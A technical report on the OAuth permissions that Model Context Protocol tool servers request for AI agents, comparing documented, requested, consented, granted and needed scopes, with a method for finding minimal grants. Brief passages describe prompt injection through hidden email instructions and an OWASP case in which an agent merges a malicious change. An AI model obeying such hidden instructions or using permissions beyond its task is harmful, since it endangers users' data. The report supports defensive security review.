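# OAuth permissions requested by AI tool servers: comparing them with documentation and user consent

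## How an AI agent gets OAuth permissions through a tool server

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account on another service without sharing the password. AI applications use it to reach mailboxes, file stores, calendars and business systems, often through an intermediary program called a tool server. When a person connects a tool server, a consent screen lists the requested permissions, called scopes, for approval. Security reviewers compare those scopes with the server's documentation, with what the person agreed to, and with what the server's tools need. The comparison matters because an AI agent (a language model that acts through software) can use every permission granted to its connection, including those its current task does not require.

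### Clients, servers and tools

Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, is the host. It runs a separate MCP client to maintain the connection to each MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers data and functions, called tools, to the application. For example, an MCP server for email might offer one tool for searching messages and another for sending them. Some servers run on the user's own computer, and others run on the machines of the company behind the service.

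The language model communicates with the server only through the host and client. The client fetches the list of tools, each with a name, description and input specification, and the host gives the list to the model. When the model selects a tool, the host intercepts the call and the client sends it to the server. The server runs the tool and returns the result for the model to use.

When a server requires authorization, the client attaches the same credential to every call, so the credential does not show whether the user asked for an action, the model chose it by mistake, or a stranger provoked it by hiding instructions in an email. *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, Google's setup guide for its own mail server, warns that such hidden instructions can let an attacker modify, steal or delete data. Google's server also asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending mail, and a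 company's administrator can block actions outright. These checks can stop calls that the credential allows, but they cannot let the agent do anything that the credential rules out.

### One authorization from start to finish

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. The resource owner is usually a person with an account, the client is the program seeking access, the resource server holds the data, and the authorization server signs the person in and issues credentials. In the standard example, which appears in the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a printing service needs someone's photos. The owner signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a separate credential, so the printing service never receives the owner's password.

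In MCP, the AI application's MCP client acts as the printing service and the MCP server as the photo site. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a connection as follows.

1. The client calls the MCP server without a credential. The server refuses the call and returns the address of a file that identifies its authorization server. The refusal may also name the scopes that the call requires, such as `files:read`.
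2. The client looks up the authorization server and obtains a client ID, which identifies the application.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The web address contains the client ID, the scopes, the address of the MCP server and a one-time challenge derived from a secret that the client keeps. This message is the authorization request.
4. The user signs in. The authorization server then shows a consent screen, which names the application and describes the access it would have, and the user approves or declines.
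5. After approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code.
6. The client sends the code and its secret directly to the authorization server. Someone who intercepted the code alone could not redeem it without the secret. In return the client receives an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
7. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the MCP server, which checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scopes cover the call.

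If the granted scopes don't cover a request, the server can reply with a scope challenge that names the missing ones, and the client can then ask the user to approve them. This is called step-up authorization.

Access tokens are meant to be short-lived, and Google's expire after an hour. A refresh token lets the client obtain a new access token without involving the user, so a single approval can keep an agent connected long after the person has forgotten giving it. Without one, users of Google's mail server have to sign in again about every hour. A client can request a refresh token by adding the `offline_access` scope. Under MCP's rules, servers should leave that scope out of their own lists because no tool depends on it. If `offline_access` appears in a request but not in the server's documentation, the client's developer probably chose to add it. The scope affects how long access lasts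 but does not widen what the agent can do in the mailbox.

### Two authorizations in a chain

The steps above give an AI application access to an MCP server, but they do not necessarily give the MCP server access to anyone's mail. If another company holds the mail, the server also needs a token from that company, which it gets through a second OAuth authorization. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a multi-hop chain, in which the MCP server is the resource server in one authorization and the client in the other. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that such relationships can cross organizational boundaries, so no single company necessarily controls the whole chain.

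The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to the upstream service, meaning the service behind the server, such as Gmail or GitHub. The Model Context Protocol (2025) also forbids sending the upstream service's token through the MCP client.

Developers can choose when the second authorization happens. In the pattern described in Cloudflare's *Authorization* guide, the user approves the AI application on the MCP server's own consent page, then immediately signs in to Google or GitHub, and the server stores the resulting token for its tools. Alternatively, the server can wait until a tool needs the upstream account and then send the client a web address for the user to open. This method, called URL mode elicitation, was added to the protocol in November 2025 and remains in the Model Context Protocol (2026)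 revision. The client must show the full address and get the user's agreement before opening it, but the sign-in takes place out of the client's view, so the AI application may have no record of which upstream scopes the user approved.

The phrase "the scopes a server requests" is ambiguous. Suppose a developer builds a mail server on Cloudflare's sample code, where the basic scope is `mcp:read`, and connects it to Gmail with the scopes listed in the Gmail instructions from Portkey, a company that sells a gateway for AI traffic. The phrase could then mean either `mcp:read` or the Gmail scopes.

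| | First authorization | Second authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Program seeking access | MCP client in the AI application | MCP server |
| Service that accepts the token | MCP server | Gmail |
| Scopes in the example | `mcp:read` | `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.send`, `gmail.modify` |
| Program that keeps the token | MCP client | MCP server |

A user who sees only the first request would conclude that the server just reads mail, but the second request also covers sending and changing it. Either request can accurately be described as "the scopes the server requests", so a reviewer who doesn't specify which one they mean can pass or fail the same server.

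The narrow scope granted first does not necessarily limit what the agent can do. A comment in Cloudflare's sample code describes the required scopes as "Advertised, not enforced", and the developer has to write the check that compares a token's scopes with those the call requires. Without that check, an agent with only `mcp:read` can send mail if the server has a tool for it, because the server uses its own, broader token to access Gmail. Anyone who broke into the server would also have that token.

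The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* addresses part of the problem. It requires proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to another company's service under a single OAuth identity, to display the specific upstream scopes on their consent page. If the developer followed this rule, a user of the example server would see the three Gmail scopes before reaching Google's own consent screen.

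Google's Gmail MCP server avoids the ambiguity because Google operates both the mail service and the server. The AI application requests Gmail scopes directly from Google, and the user goes through one authorization.

### Servers with no scopes to compare

MCP makes authorization optional, and Zhou and colleagues sort remote servers into those with no authentication, those that accept a static token or API key, and those that use OAuth. An API key is a string that a service issues and a user or administrator pastes into a configuration file. The service may limit what the key can do, but no program requests scopes and no consent screen appears, so there is no request or consent to compare with the documentation. This report therefore leaves out servers that use static tokens or API keys, as well as servers that let anyone call their tools.

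A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the local environment and skip the first authorization, but it may still run the second. For example, the code of one popular community server, since archived by its maintainer, requests `gmail.modify` and `gmail.settings.basic`, according to Drag's *Gmail MCP Server* (2026), a guide from an email-software vendor. Such a server belongs in the comparison because of its upstream request, even if it skips the first authorization.

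### Five lists of scopes

For any one authorization, a reviewer can draw up five lists.

- Documented scopes (D) are the permissions that the server's documentation states or clearly implies. D can fall behind the software, because a developer can add a scope to the code without editing the page that describes it.
- Requested scopes (R) are the scopes in the authorization request. R can exceed D because the client assembles the first request, and a general-purpose client without guidance may ask for every scope that the server publishes.
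- Consented scopes (C) are the permissions that the consent screen showed and the user approved. C can differ from R when the screen paraphrases or leaves out scopes, and an authorization server that remembers an earlier approval may show no screen at all.
- Granted scopes (G) are the scopes that the issued token carries. G can be smaller than R, since an authorization server may issue only some of what the client requested; Cloudflare's sample code drops any scope that is not on the server's own list.
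- Needed scopes (N) are a smallest set with which the server's tools, or one task, can work. N can be much smaller than G, and it depends on whether the reviewer asks about the whole server or a single job.

The guide for Google's mail server, for example, lists four scopes for 30 tools. Only the tool that creates mail filters needs `gmail.settings.basic`, so a person who never creates filters through the agent can do without that scope. A person who only wants summaries of old threads should need only `gmail.readonly`. The four scopes may be exactly right for the full set of tools and still be far more than that person needs.

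A server with two authorizations has two sets of five lists, and it is easy to make mistakes when comparing lists from different sets. In the example above, a documentation page that mentions only `mcp:read` matches the first token's scopes exactly but omits all of the second's. Scope names are only a starting point, because one broad scope can allow more than several narrow ones. The deciding factor is the footprint, the set of operations that a grant allows.

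### Two senses of scope creep

Writers on MCP security use "scope creep" and related terms for two different faults. One is an excessive first request. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists tools that request broader access than they require under "Excessive Permissions". R is too large from the start, so a single inspection can reveal the fault.

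The other fault is that permissions grow after they are granted. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes rankings of software risks, placed this second in its list for MCP. In OWASP's *MCP02:2025* (2025), scope creep occurs when an agent's or tool's temporary or narrow permissions expand over time, for convenience or through careless configuration, until the agent holds broad or administrative powers. In OWASP's first scenario, a developer grants write access to a code repository for a temporary test, and the access stays in place. A malicious contributor later submits a crafted change, and the agent merges it into the main code without review. OWASP's warning signs include permissions that never expire and changes that nobody logs.

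A server can become over-privileged even if every permission was justified when it was granted. Microsoft's *MCP02*, a guide to the same entry, gives a hypothetical example of a team whose server at first only reads GitHub repositories. After six months a new feature needs write access, and a developer grants it. A year later the team retires the feature but leaves the write access in place, where an attacker who steals a developer's credentials could use it. In terms of the five lists, N shrank and G stayed the same, so the server was over-privileged from the day the feature ended.

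OWASP's entry covers service accounts and administrative roles as well as OAuth, and some forms of permission growth are harder in OAuth. A client cannot use a refresh token to add scopes. It has to send a new authorization request, which normally brings up a new consent screen. Permissions can still accumulate over a series of approvals, since MCP clients that need an extra scope are supposed to request the earlier ones along with it. A service can also widen what a scope allows without changing its name, which MCP's security guide lists among common mistakes. R, C and G then look the same as before, and only a dated record of what the scope used to permit would show the change.

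A server can also add tools without changing the permissions a user has already granted. An earlier version of Google's mail guide listed nine tools and two scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. Drag recorded the same two scopes in July 2026, when the server could write drafts but had no tool for sending them. Google has since expanded the server to 30 tools, including sending, and four scopes. Because Google updated the guide, the larger request is not creep relative to the documented scopes (D). Someone who connected under the old guide holds a token with two scopes, and tools that depend on the other two should fail until that person approves them. But a new tool that needs only the old scopes, such as one that fetches a single message, can start working without a new consent screen.

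## What the protocol documents say about choosing scopes

The client writes the authorization request, but other parties help decide the requested scopes (R). The MCP server can suggest scopes, a user can configure them, and the authorization server can issue a token with different scopes. Three OAuth standards and five dated revisions of MCP define these roles, which have changed enough that an old client and a new one can send different requests to the same server.

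In the protocol documents, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation that developers can depart from for good reason, and "may" an option. Many of the rules on scopes are recommendations, so a client can request broad scopes and still comply.

### The choice under OAuth's own rules

RFC 6749, the core standard edited by Hardt, lets the client list the scopes it wants, and each one adds to the access requested. The authorization server defines the scope names. Jones and Hardt (2012) note in RFC 6750, a companion standard, that no central registry of these names exists, so `read` can mean different things at different services.

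The authorization server makes the final decision on scopes, and it may ignore all or part of the client's list because of its own policy or the user's instructions. If the token's scopes differ from the requested ones, the server must report to the client which scopes it granted. The server could grant a scope that the client never requested and still meet this rule, as long as it reported that scope to the client. The client usually cannot read the token, so this report is often its best record of the granted scopes (G). If the reply contains no scope value, the client can assume that G equals R.

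If a client leaves out the scope list, the authorization server must either apply a default set or reject the request. The server should document its default set, which may not be small.

Two later mechanisms let the service that holds the data suggest scopes. Under RFC 6750, a service that refuses a call may name the scopes the call needs. This message is not meant for display to users, so a person normally sees only the consent screen that follows. *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (RFC 9728), by Jones, Hunt and Parecki, is for clients with no prior knowledge of a service, and describes a file that the service publishes about itself. The file should include a list called `scopes_supported`, but the service may omit some scopes. Jones and colleagues warn that the list is "not meant to indicate that an OAuth client should request all scopes", and a client should still request as little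 as the operation allows.

That advice is easy to follow for a photo-printing service, whose developers know it needs only photos. An MCP client connects to servers that its developers may never have heard of, so they lack comparable knowledge of what each scope is for.

### How MCP arrived at an order of choice

The November 2024 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) left authorization out of the core protocol, so it had no rule for choosing scopes. The March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, but its authorization rules mentioned scopes only in the description of an error code, so each client's developer decided which scopes to request.

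The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol moved sign-in and token issuing to a dedicated authorization server, as Parecki (2025), who helped write RFC 9728, noted when the revision came out. The revision also required servers that use authorization to provide the RFC 9728 file. This gave clients a standard place to look for a list of scopes, but no instructions for using the list.

The instruction came in November 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) told clients to choose the scopes for a first connection in this order:

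1. Use the scopes named in the server's first refusal, if it names any.
2. Otherwise, request everything in `scopes_supported`.
3. If the server publishes no such list, send no scope parameter.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, keeps this order. The larger change that month affected what happens after the first connection.

| Revision | How the client chooses its first scopes | What happens when a token lacks a scope |
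|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization in the core protocol | No rule |
| March 2025 | No rule | Server returns an error |
| June 2025 | No rule, but servers must publish an RFC 9728 file | Server returns an error |
| November 2025 | First refusal, then the whole list, then no scopes | Server names scopes, preferably including earlier ones; client asks again |
| July 2026 | Same order | Server names the scopes for this operation; client adds them to earlier ones |

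The order gives the server's developer most of the control over R. If a server publishes eight scopes but names only `files:read` in its first refusal, a client that follows the order requests only `files:read`. If the developer removes that scope from the refusal, the same client requests all eight, although the tools and the documentation have not changed. A reviewer who finds a broad first request should therefore check the refusal before attributing the request to a fault in the client.

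The instruction to request the whole list is in tension with RFC 9728, which warns against doing so. The November 2025 revision justified the instruction on the grounds that general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to pick among its scopes, and that asking for all of them lets the authorization server and the user decide at the consent stage. This reasoning relies on a consent screen where the user can refuse individual scopes, which many people may not get. The July 2026 revision omits this explanation.

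Both revisions also describe `scopes_supported` as the minimal set of scopes for basic functionality, with more requested later through step-up authorization. Requesting every scope on such a list would do little harm. But RFC 9728 defines the list more loosely, as scopes that clients use to request access to the service. If a developer follows RFC 9728 and publishes every scope, including administrative ones, compliant MCP clients will request them all. Neither the MCP specification nor RFC 9728 requires developers to keep the list short.

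### What happened when lists came into use

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, changed its behavior to match the order in March 2026. According to the GitHub pull request *use scopes_supported for OAuth when present on MCP servers* (jgershen-oai, 2026), Codex had been ignoring published lists and typically started OAuth with no scopes unless the user supplied some. After the change, Codex looked for scopes first in the login command, then in its configuration, then in the server's published list. If it found none, it sent none.

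Whether the change gave Codex more access depended on each authorization server's default for an empty request. If the default was read-only access and the server's published list also included writing, the new request was broader. If the default was full access, the new request could only be the same or narrower. The pull request's stated purpose was to make compliant servers easier to connect to, and it has no figures on how tokens changed.

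Codex does not save the scopes it discovers, so a reviewer cannot see from its configuration file what it requested. If an authorization server rejects the discovered scopes, Codex's command-line login retries once with none, so one connection can involve two different requests. The order in the pull request also omits scopes named in the server's first refusal, which MCP puts ahead of the list. If a server relied on those scopes to keep the first request small, a client following only that order would miss them.

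OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, its documentation page for connecting Codex to servers, gives a different order from the pull request, in which Codex requests the server's published scopes and uses the configured ones only when the server publishes none. If a user configures `files:read` for a server that publishes both `files:read` and `files:write`, Codex requests only `files:read` under the pull request's order and both scopes under the documented order. The scope parameter in the address that opens in the browser shows which order a given copy of Codex followed.

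Sumo Logic, which sells software for analysing logs, announced in an August release note, *MCP Server Publishes Supported OAuth Scopes* (2026), that its server now publishes `scopes_supported`, a list meant to reduce access. The company wrote that a properly implemented client would use the list to request only the scopes relevant to MCP "instead of every scope available in your org", which would limit the token to the smaller set. Sumo Logic did not give the size of either set, and clients that ignore the list would not benefit from it. Still, the note shows that a client can request every scope in an organisation when a server offers no guidance.

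### Challenges that go beyond the published list

After the first connection, the client learns which scopes an operation needs from the server's scope challenge. Under the July 2026 text, the server should name all of them in a single challenge. MCP is stricter here than RFC 6750, which makes naming the scopes optional. The client must treat the named scopes as authoritative for the current operation.

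The client must also not assume that the challenge matches the published list, because the challenge may name the same scopes, fewer, more, or a partly different set. Servers should be consistent, but they don't have to publish every scope they might ask for. A server could publish `files:read` alone and later ask for `files:write` and `settings:admin` without breaking the rule. An audit can therefore start from the published list but can't treat it as an upper limit on R.

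Servers may also determine the required scopes from a call's arguments. Saving a file might require one scope for a private folder and two for a shared one. A reviewer who calls every tool once can therefore miss some scopes. Reading the code that builds the challenges is more reliable, where it is available.

RFC 9728 describes a risk in following the challenge. A malicious service could name a scope that belongs to another, legitimate service. The client would obtain a token with that scope and hand it to the malicious service, which could then use it at the legitimate one. To prevent this, MCP requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it. Clients must also name the intended server when they request a token, even if the authorization server does not support this. These rules limit where a token works, but a server can still ask for more of its own scopes than the operation needs.

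In February 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) recorded that developers could build scope challenges, but that the protocol had no guidance for defining, managing and challenging scopes for individual tools, so every implementation relied on its own developer. The group also identified a timing problem. A challenge is sent in the status code and headers at the start of an HTTP reply, so if a server starts streaming its reply before the tool has checked permissions, it may be too late to send one. The group concluded that the check had to happen earlier in the call.

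### The loop in WunderGraph's test

A gap in the November 2025 rules showed up when WunderGraph tried to use step-up authorization as intended. WunderGraph makes software that combines a company's data services behind one interface and can offer operations on them as MCP tools. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes connecting WunderGraph's server to the official example client from MCP's TypeScript software development kit. The server assigned a scope to each tool and named only `employees:read` in its first refusal.

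Reading employee records worked. Then the client tried to change an employee's recorded mood, which needed `employees:write`, and this happened:

1. The server refused the call and named `employees:write`.
2. The client asked for a new token with `employees:write` only, replacing its earlier scope.
3. The new token could write but no longer read.
4. The next request that needed `employees:read` failed, and the server named that scope.
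5. The client asked for a token with `employees:read` only, and the cycle began again.

The browser kept opening for authorization because one line of the client's code overwrote the stored scopes instead of adding to them.

This is not clearly a violation of the rules. The November 2025 text told clients to treat the challenge as authoritative "for satisfying the current request", and its step-up instructions told them to choose scopes in the same order of preference as for a first connection, which puts the scopes in the challenge first. A developer could reasonably conclude that the challenge contained the complete set to request. The same text left it to servers to prevent the loss of earlier permissions. It recommended that the server name the relevant scopes the client already had along with the new ones, and it described an "extended" approach that also included related scopes that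 often go together.

Soormally objected to making servers include earlier scopes in a challenge. RFC 6750 defines the scopes in a challenge as those needed for the requested resource, so adding earlier ones mixes the operation's requirements with the client's history. It also forces the server to check which scopes each client already holds. MCP's own security guidance advised precise challenges, and a server that followed it ran into the loop with this client. Soormally acknowledged that the goal may have been to keep clients simple, since a client that receives the full set doesn't need to keep track of earlier scopes.

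Retry limits, which the November text already recommended, would have stopped the browser from opening endlessly, but the user still could not have had read and write access at the same time. WunderGraph's workaround was an optional setting that adds the token's existing scopes to each challenge, for clients that don't accumulate scopes themselves.

Soormally proposed three clarifications to the specification: that a challenge should describe only the requested operation, that clients should combine its scopes with their existing ones, and that "authoritative" should not mean "exclusive". The July 2026 text contains all three. Clients are now responsible for accumulating scopes, so servers no longer have to include earlier ones. The text also drops the three approaches, including the extended one, under which servers could request more scopes than the operation required.

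### Requests that only grow

The new rule fixes the loop by making the client request a union, meaning every scope in either of two sets. The sets are the scopes that it requested before and the scopes in the current challenge. If R₀ is the first request and Sₖ is the set of scopes in the *k*th challenge, each new request is

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ ∪ Sₖ

For example, a hypothetical file server might refuse a client's first request and name `files:read` as the scope it needs. The client requests that scope, and the user approves. When the agent then tries to save an edited file, the server names `files:write`, and the client requests both scopes. When the agent later tries to share a file, the server names `files:share`, and the client requests all three. Sharing may need only `files:share`, but the new token also covers the other two scopes.

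A request built this way never shrinks, because the procedure has no step for dropping a scope after the work that needed it is done. The final set of scopes depends on everything the agent has tried, including calls it made by mistake or because of instructions hidden in a document. The user can refuse each addition. But a client that acts on its own behalf, with no user present, may attempt step-up authorization too, and then only the authorization server's policy can block an addition.

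Adding a scope name doesn't always add access. If `files:write` already includes reading, a token with both `files:read` and `files:write` allows no more than a token with `files:write` alone. MCP requires servers to account for such hierarchies when they check a token, which saves the user from unnecessary challenges.

OAuth (RFC 6749) lets a client with a refresh token request an access token with fewer scopes than the user approved, without another consent screen. A client could use a read-only token for reading and keep the full approval for requests that need more access. The MCP rules on step-up and refresh tokens neither require nor recommend this.

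An agent can also request more scopes at the start instead of adding them as needed. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force from two Huawei authors, would have an agent collect the scopes for all the steps of a workflow and request them in a single authorization, to save users from repeated prompts. The approach seems best suited to work whose steps the agent can predict. If the agent plans badly, the user approves scopes that it never uses, whereas with step-up authorization the agent has to attempt an operation before requesting more scopes.

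### Asking again for a declined scope

The July 2026 text is inconsistent about whether a client should ask again for scopes the user has declined. The passage on choosing scopes recommends combining the new scopes with those "previously granted", while the step-by-step procedure combines them with the client's "previously requested" set. The results are the same if the user approves everything. If the user in the file server example approves reading but declines writing, only the step-by-step procedure would include writing in a later request for a different scope.

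| Event | Scopes in the challenge | Next request, if built on earlier requests | Next request, if built on earlier grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client connects, and the user approves | `files:read` | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Agent tries to save a file, and the user declines writing | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Agent tries to share a file | `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:share` |

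A client that follows the numbered procedure to the letter requests `files:write` again, although sharing does not need it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, also describes the rule as preserving previously requested scopes. However, the procedure's stated purpose is to preserve permissions that the user has granted, and adding the new scopes to the granted ones would do that. Clients can tell which scopes were granted because the authorization server must report any difference between the request and the grant.

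The retry limits offer only partial protection. Clients are supposed to track repeated attempts for the same resource and operation, so a client should eventually stop asking for the write scope when the agent keeps trying to save. But sharing is a different operation, and the request for it includes the declined write scope again. If the consent screen offers only a single yes or no, a user who wants to share a file must also accept writing or give up sharing. A reviewer can test for this by declining a scope, triggering a challenge for another one, and reading the scope parameter in the new request.

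### No rule ties scopes to documentation

None of these rules requires anyone to compare the requested scopes with the documented scopes (D). RFC 6749 comes closest by recommending that the authorization server document its scope requirements and any default. This applies to whoever runs the authorization server, which may be a different organization from the one that wrote the MCP server and its documentation, and it does not cover which scopes each tool needs.

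RFC 9728 lets a service link to a page of information for developers, but the link is optional and the page does not have to mention scopes. The MCP revisions have detailed rules for passing scope names from the server to the client and on to the authorization server, but none for explaining the names to people. A server can therefore request `files:write`, describe itself as read-only on its website, and still follow the protocol's rules on scopes.

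Comparing a client's request with `scopes_supported`, the machine-readable list that the server publishes, would often be circular. When the first refusal names no scopes, the client copies its request from that list, so R matches it automatically. The server can also change the list at any time, and a client may be working from a cached copy. A useful comparison needs a description written for people, such as a setup guide or a list of tools, together with a dated copy of the published list and the request that the client sent.

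## How to tell whether one grant is larger than another

Comparing any two of the five lists means deciding whether one set of scopes allows more than another. Reading the scope names or counting them can give the wrong answer, though either is quicker than working out what the scopes allow.

### Why names and counts mislead

OAuth sets no pattern for scope names. Microsoft Graph, the main interface through which outside apps reach Microsoft 365 data, has its own scheme. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 apps by Longo and colleagues, explains that each Graph name gives a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. `User.Read` lets an app read the profile of the person who signed in, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profile of everyone in the organization. Someone who doesn't know the scheme could easily miss the difference.

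Scope names can wrongly suggest that one grant includes another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares two Google Analytics scopes, `analytics.readonly` and `analytics.edit`. The read-only scope allows 73 methods (operations that a program can call) across three Google services, and the editing scope allows 148 methods across two. At least one service therefore accepts the read-only scope but not the editing one, so the editing scope doesn't include everything the read-only scope allows.

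Counting scopes doesn't show which grant is larger because many scopes overlap, as Google notes in its list. Xu looked at the 202 Google APIs that have at least two scopes and found that, in 5,879 of 8,952 pairs of scopes, both scopes allowed exactly the same methods.

A longer list of permissions can be safer than a shorter one. To manage app registrations in Microsoft Graph, a program can hold the single permission `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which gives it access to 243 endpoints (addresses that a program can call), 153 of which change something. It can instead hold two permissions, `AppRegistration.Create` and `Directory.Read.All`, which together give it access to 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change something. The single permission looks smaller on a consent screen, but it allows more than seven times as many kinds of change.

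### Comparing footprints

A more reliable comparison starts from operations. Xu defines M(s) as the set of operations that a service allows the holder of scope s to perform. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its footprint A(F) is everything that at least one of those scopes allows:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over every scope s in F

F is no larger than G, written F ⊑ G, when G allows everything that F allows:

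F ⊑ G if and only if A(F) ⊆ A(G)

One grant is larger than another if it allows every operation the other allows and at least one more. Two grants that allow the same operations are equal, even if their names differ. If each grant allows an operation that the other doesn't, the two are incomparable.

For an MCP server's own scopes, the operations are the server's tools. M(s) has to reflect what the server enforces, so if the server never checks `mcp:read`, M(`mcp:read`) contains every tool.

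A grant is sufficient for a task T, which is a set of operations, if its footprint covers all of them, that is, if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no sufficient grant has a strictly smaller footprint. This is a version of the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents' add-on skills can do, quotes their wording, "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This wording implies that there is one least set, but a task can have several minimal grants.

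### Finding the minimal grants

Consider an invented file service with four scopes.

| Scope | Operations it allows |
|---|---|
| `files.read` | list, open |
| `files.edit` | list, open, save, delete |
| `files.sync` | list, open, save, change settings |
| `files.all` | list, open, save, delete, change settings, share |

An agent has to open a file and save it. The minimal grants come out in three steps.

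1. For each operation in the task, list the scopes that allow it. All four scopes allow opening. Saving works with `files.edit`, `files.sync` or `files.all`.
2. Find the combinations that include at least one scope from every list. Such a combination is a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any scope would leave some operation uncovered. The minimal hitting sets here are `files.edit`, `files.sync` and `files.all`, each on its own. The pair `files.read` and `files.edit` also works, but `files.read` adds nothing to it.
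3. Compare the footprints and discard any that strictly contains another. `files.all` drops out because it allows everything that `files.edit` allows and more.

The search can ignore combinations with redundant scopes because removing a redundant scope never enlarges the footprint.

The two remaining grants each allow an operation that the task doesn't use, because the service has no scope that allows only saving. `files.edit` also lets the agent delete files, and `files.sync` also lets it change settings. Neither grant contains the other, so the service has no single smallest grant for this task. A minimal grant is therefore the least that the service offers, which may be more than the task needs.

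### How often the smallest grant is not unique

Xu ran this calculation on tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's Discovery Service, which describes its APIs in machine-readable files, covered 517 APIs and 23,852 methods. Of these methods, 10,859 accepted more than one scope, and one accepted 73. The scopes listed for a method are alternatives. In an example from Google's *Use the Discovery API*, the method that enables a cloud service accepts either `cloud-platform` or `service.management`, and the guide leaves the choice to the developer.

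Microsoft's table links 919 Graph permissions to endpoints. Xu treated work accounts, personal accounts and apps acting without a signed-in user as separate cases, which gave 22,305 endpoint entries in total.

Xu then generated tasks from the structure of the tables. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one kind of object, such as a dataset, provided that object has 2 to 25 methods. A Graph task groups 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. Xu also drew random sets of methods from individual Google APIs.

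| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no unique smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Google, one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of two, three or five methods | 8,340 for each size | 3.4–4.0% |
| Graph, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, apps without a signed-in user | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |

A reviewer could therefore identify a single smallest grant for nearly all the Google tasks and about 70% of the Graph tasks. The figure for personal accounts is based on only 24 tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes for each service.

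These rates describe the published tables, and the problem could be rarer or more common in practice. An agent that mostly summarizes mail would have a different mix of tasks, and Xu notes that there is no public record of which operations deployed agents perform.

Scope catalogs alone don't show how often incomparable grants cause a problem, because the problem arises only when those grants can do the same job. In Graph, 99.7% of permission pairs for work accounts are incomparable, but mostly because they cover unrelated things, such as mail and device settings. Gmail has 14 scopes, and seven of them form a group in which none contains another.

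When a task has several competing minimal grants, they can differ greatly in size. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant gives access to 6 endpoints and another to 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's app-development platform, one allows 248 methods and another 12,247. More typically, the widest minimal grant allowed two to four times as many operations as the narrowest. It allowed more than ten times as many in 16.7% of the distinct sets of competing grants for Google resources and 27.5% of those for Microsoft Graph work accounts.

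Requesting scopes one step at a time, as MCP recommends, added little excess permission in Xu's test of 23,448 workflows, each made up of two to eight methods from one Google API. Choosing the narrowest minimal grant at every step produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of cases. Choosing the widest at every step produced a larger grant than necessary in 5.5%. The test covers single workflows, so it doesn't include the scopes that an MCP client carries over from earlier, finished tasks.

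### One task, two answers

Either of two minimal grants is enough to read information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` grant covers viewing and managing BigQuery data, while `cloud-platform.read-only` covers viewing data across Google Cloud.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods counted as changing data | 144 | 61 |
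| Google services reached | 10 | 27 |

The footprints alone don't determine which scope is safer, because that depends on the main worry. The read-only scope is safer if the worry is that hidden instructions could make an agent delete tables, while `bigquery` is safer if the worry is that the agent could leak data from elsewhere in the company's cloud.

Some of the 61 methods counted as making changes under a read-only scope may only read data. Xu classified methods by their HTTP verb, such as GET or POST, and excluded POST methods whose names suggested reading. This rule is approximate. For example, in Google's BigQuery file of 14 March 2026, `cloud-platform.read-only` is enough to call `jobs.query`, which runs a database query and uses POST even when the query only reads.

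The example also depends on which Google document a reviewer consults. For each of BigQuery's two project methods, `projects.list` and `projects.getServiceAccount`, the March 2026 file lists three scopes, the pair above and the much broader `cloud-platform`. But Google Cloud's *Method* page for `projects.list` adds a fourth, `bigquery.readonly`, and Google Cloud lists the same four for `projects.getServiceAccount`.

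In July 2020, the file still listed `bigquery.readonly`, and every BigQuery method that accepted it also accepted both scopes in Xu's pair. If Google's servers still accept `bigquery.readonly`, and it still allows only what both of the other scopes allow, then it is smaller than either and the task has a single smallest grant after all. A test call with a token that carries only `bigquery.readonly` would show whether the servers accept it.

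### Why a privilege level doesn't settle it

Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. This doesn't fully resolve these difficulties, because comparing levels gives a result for any two rated permissions, even when they have no real order.

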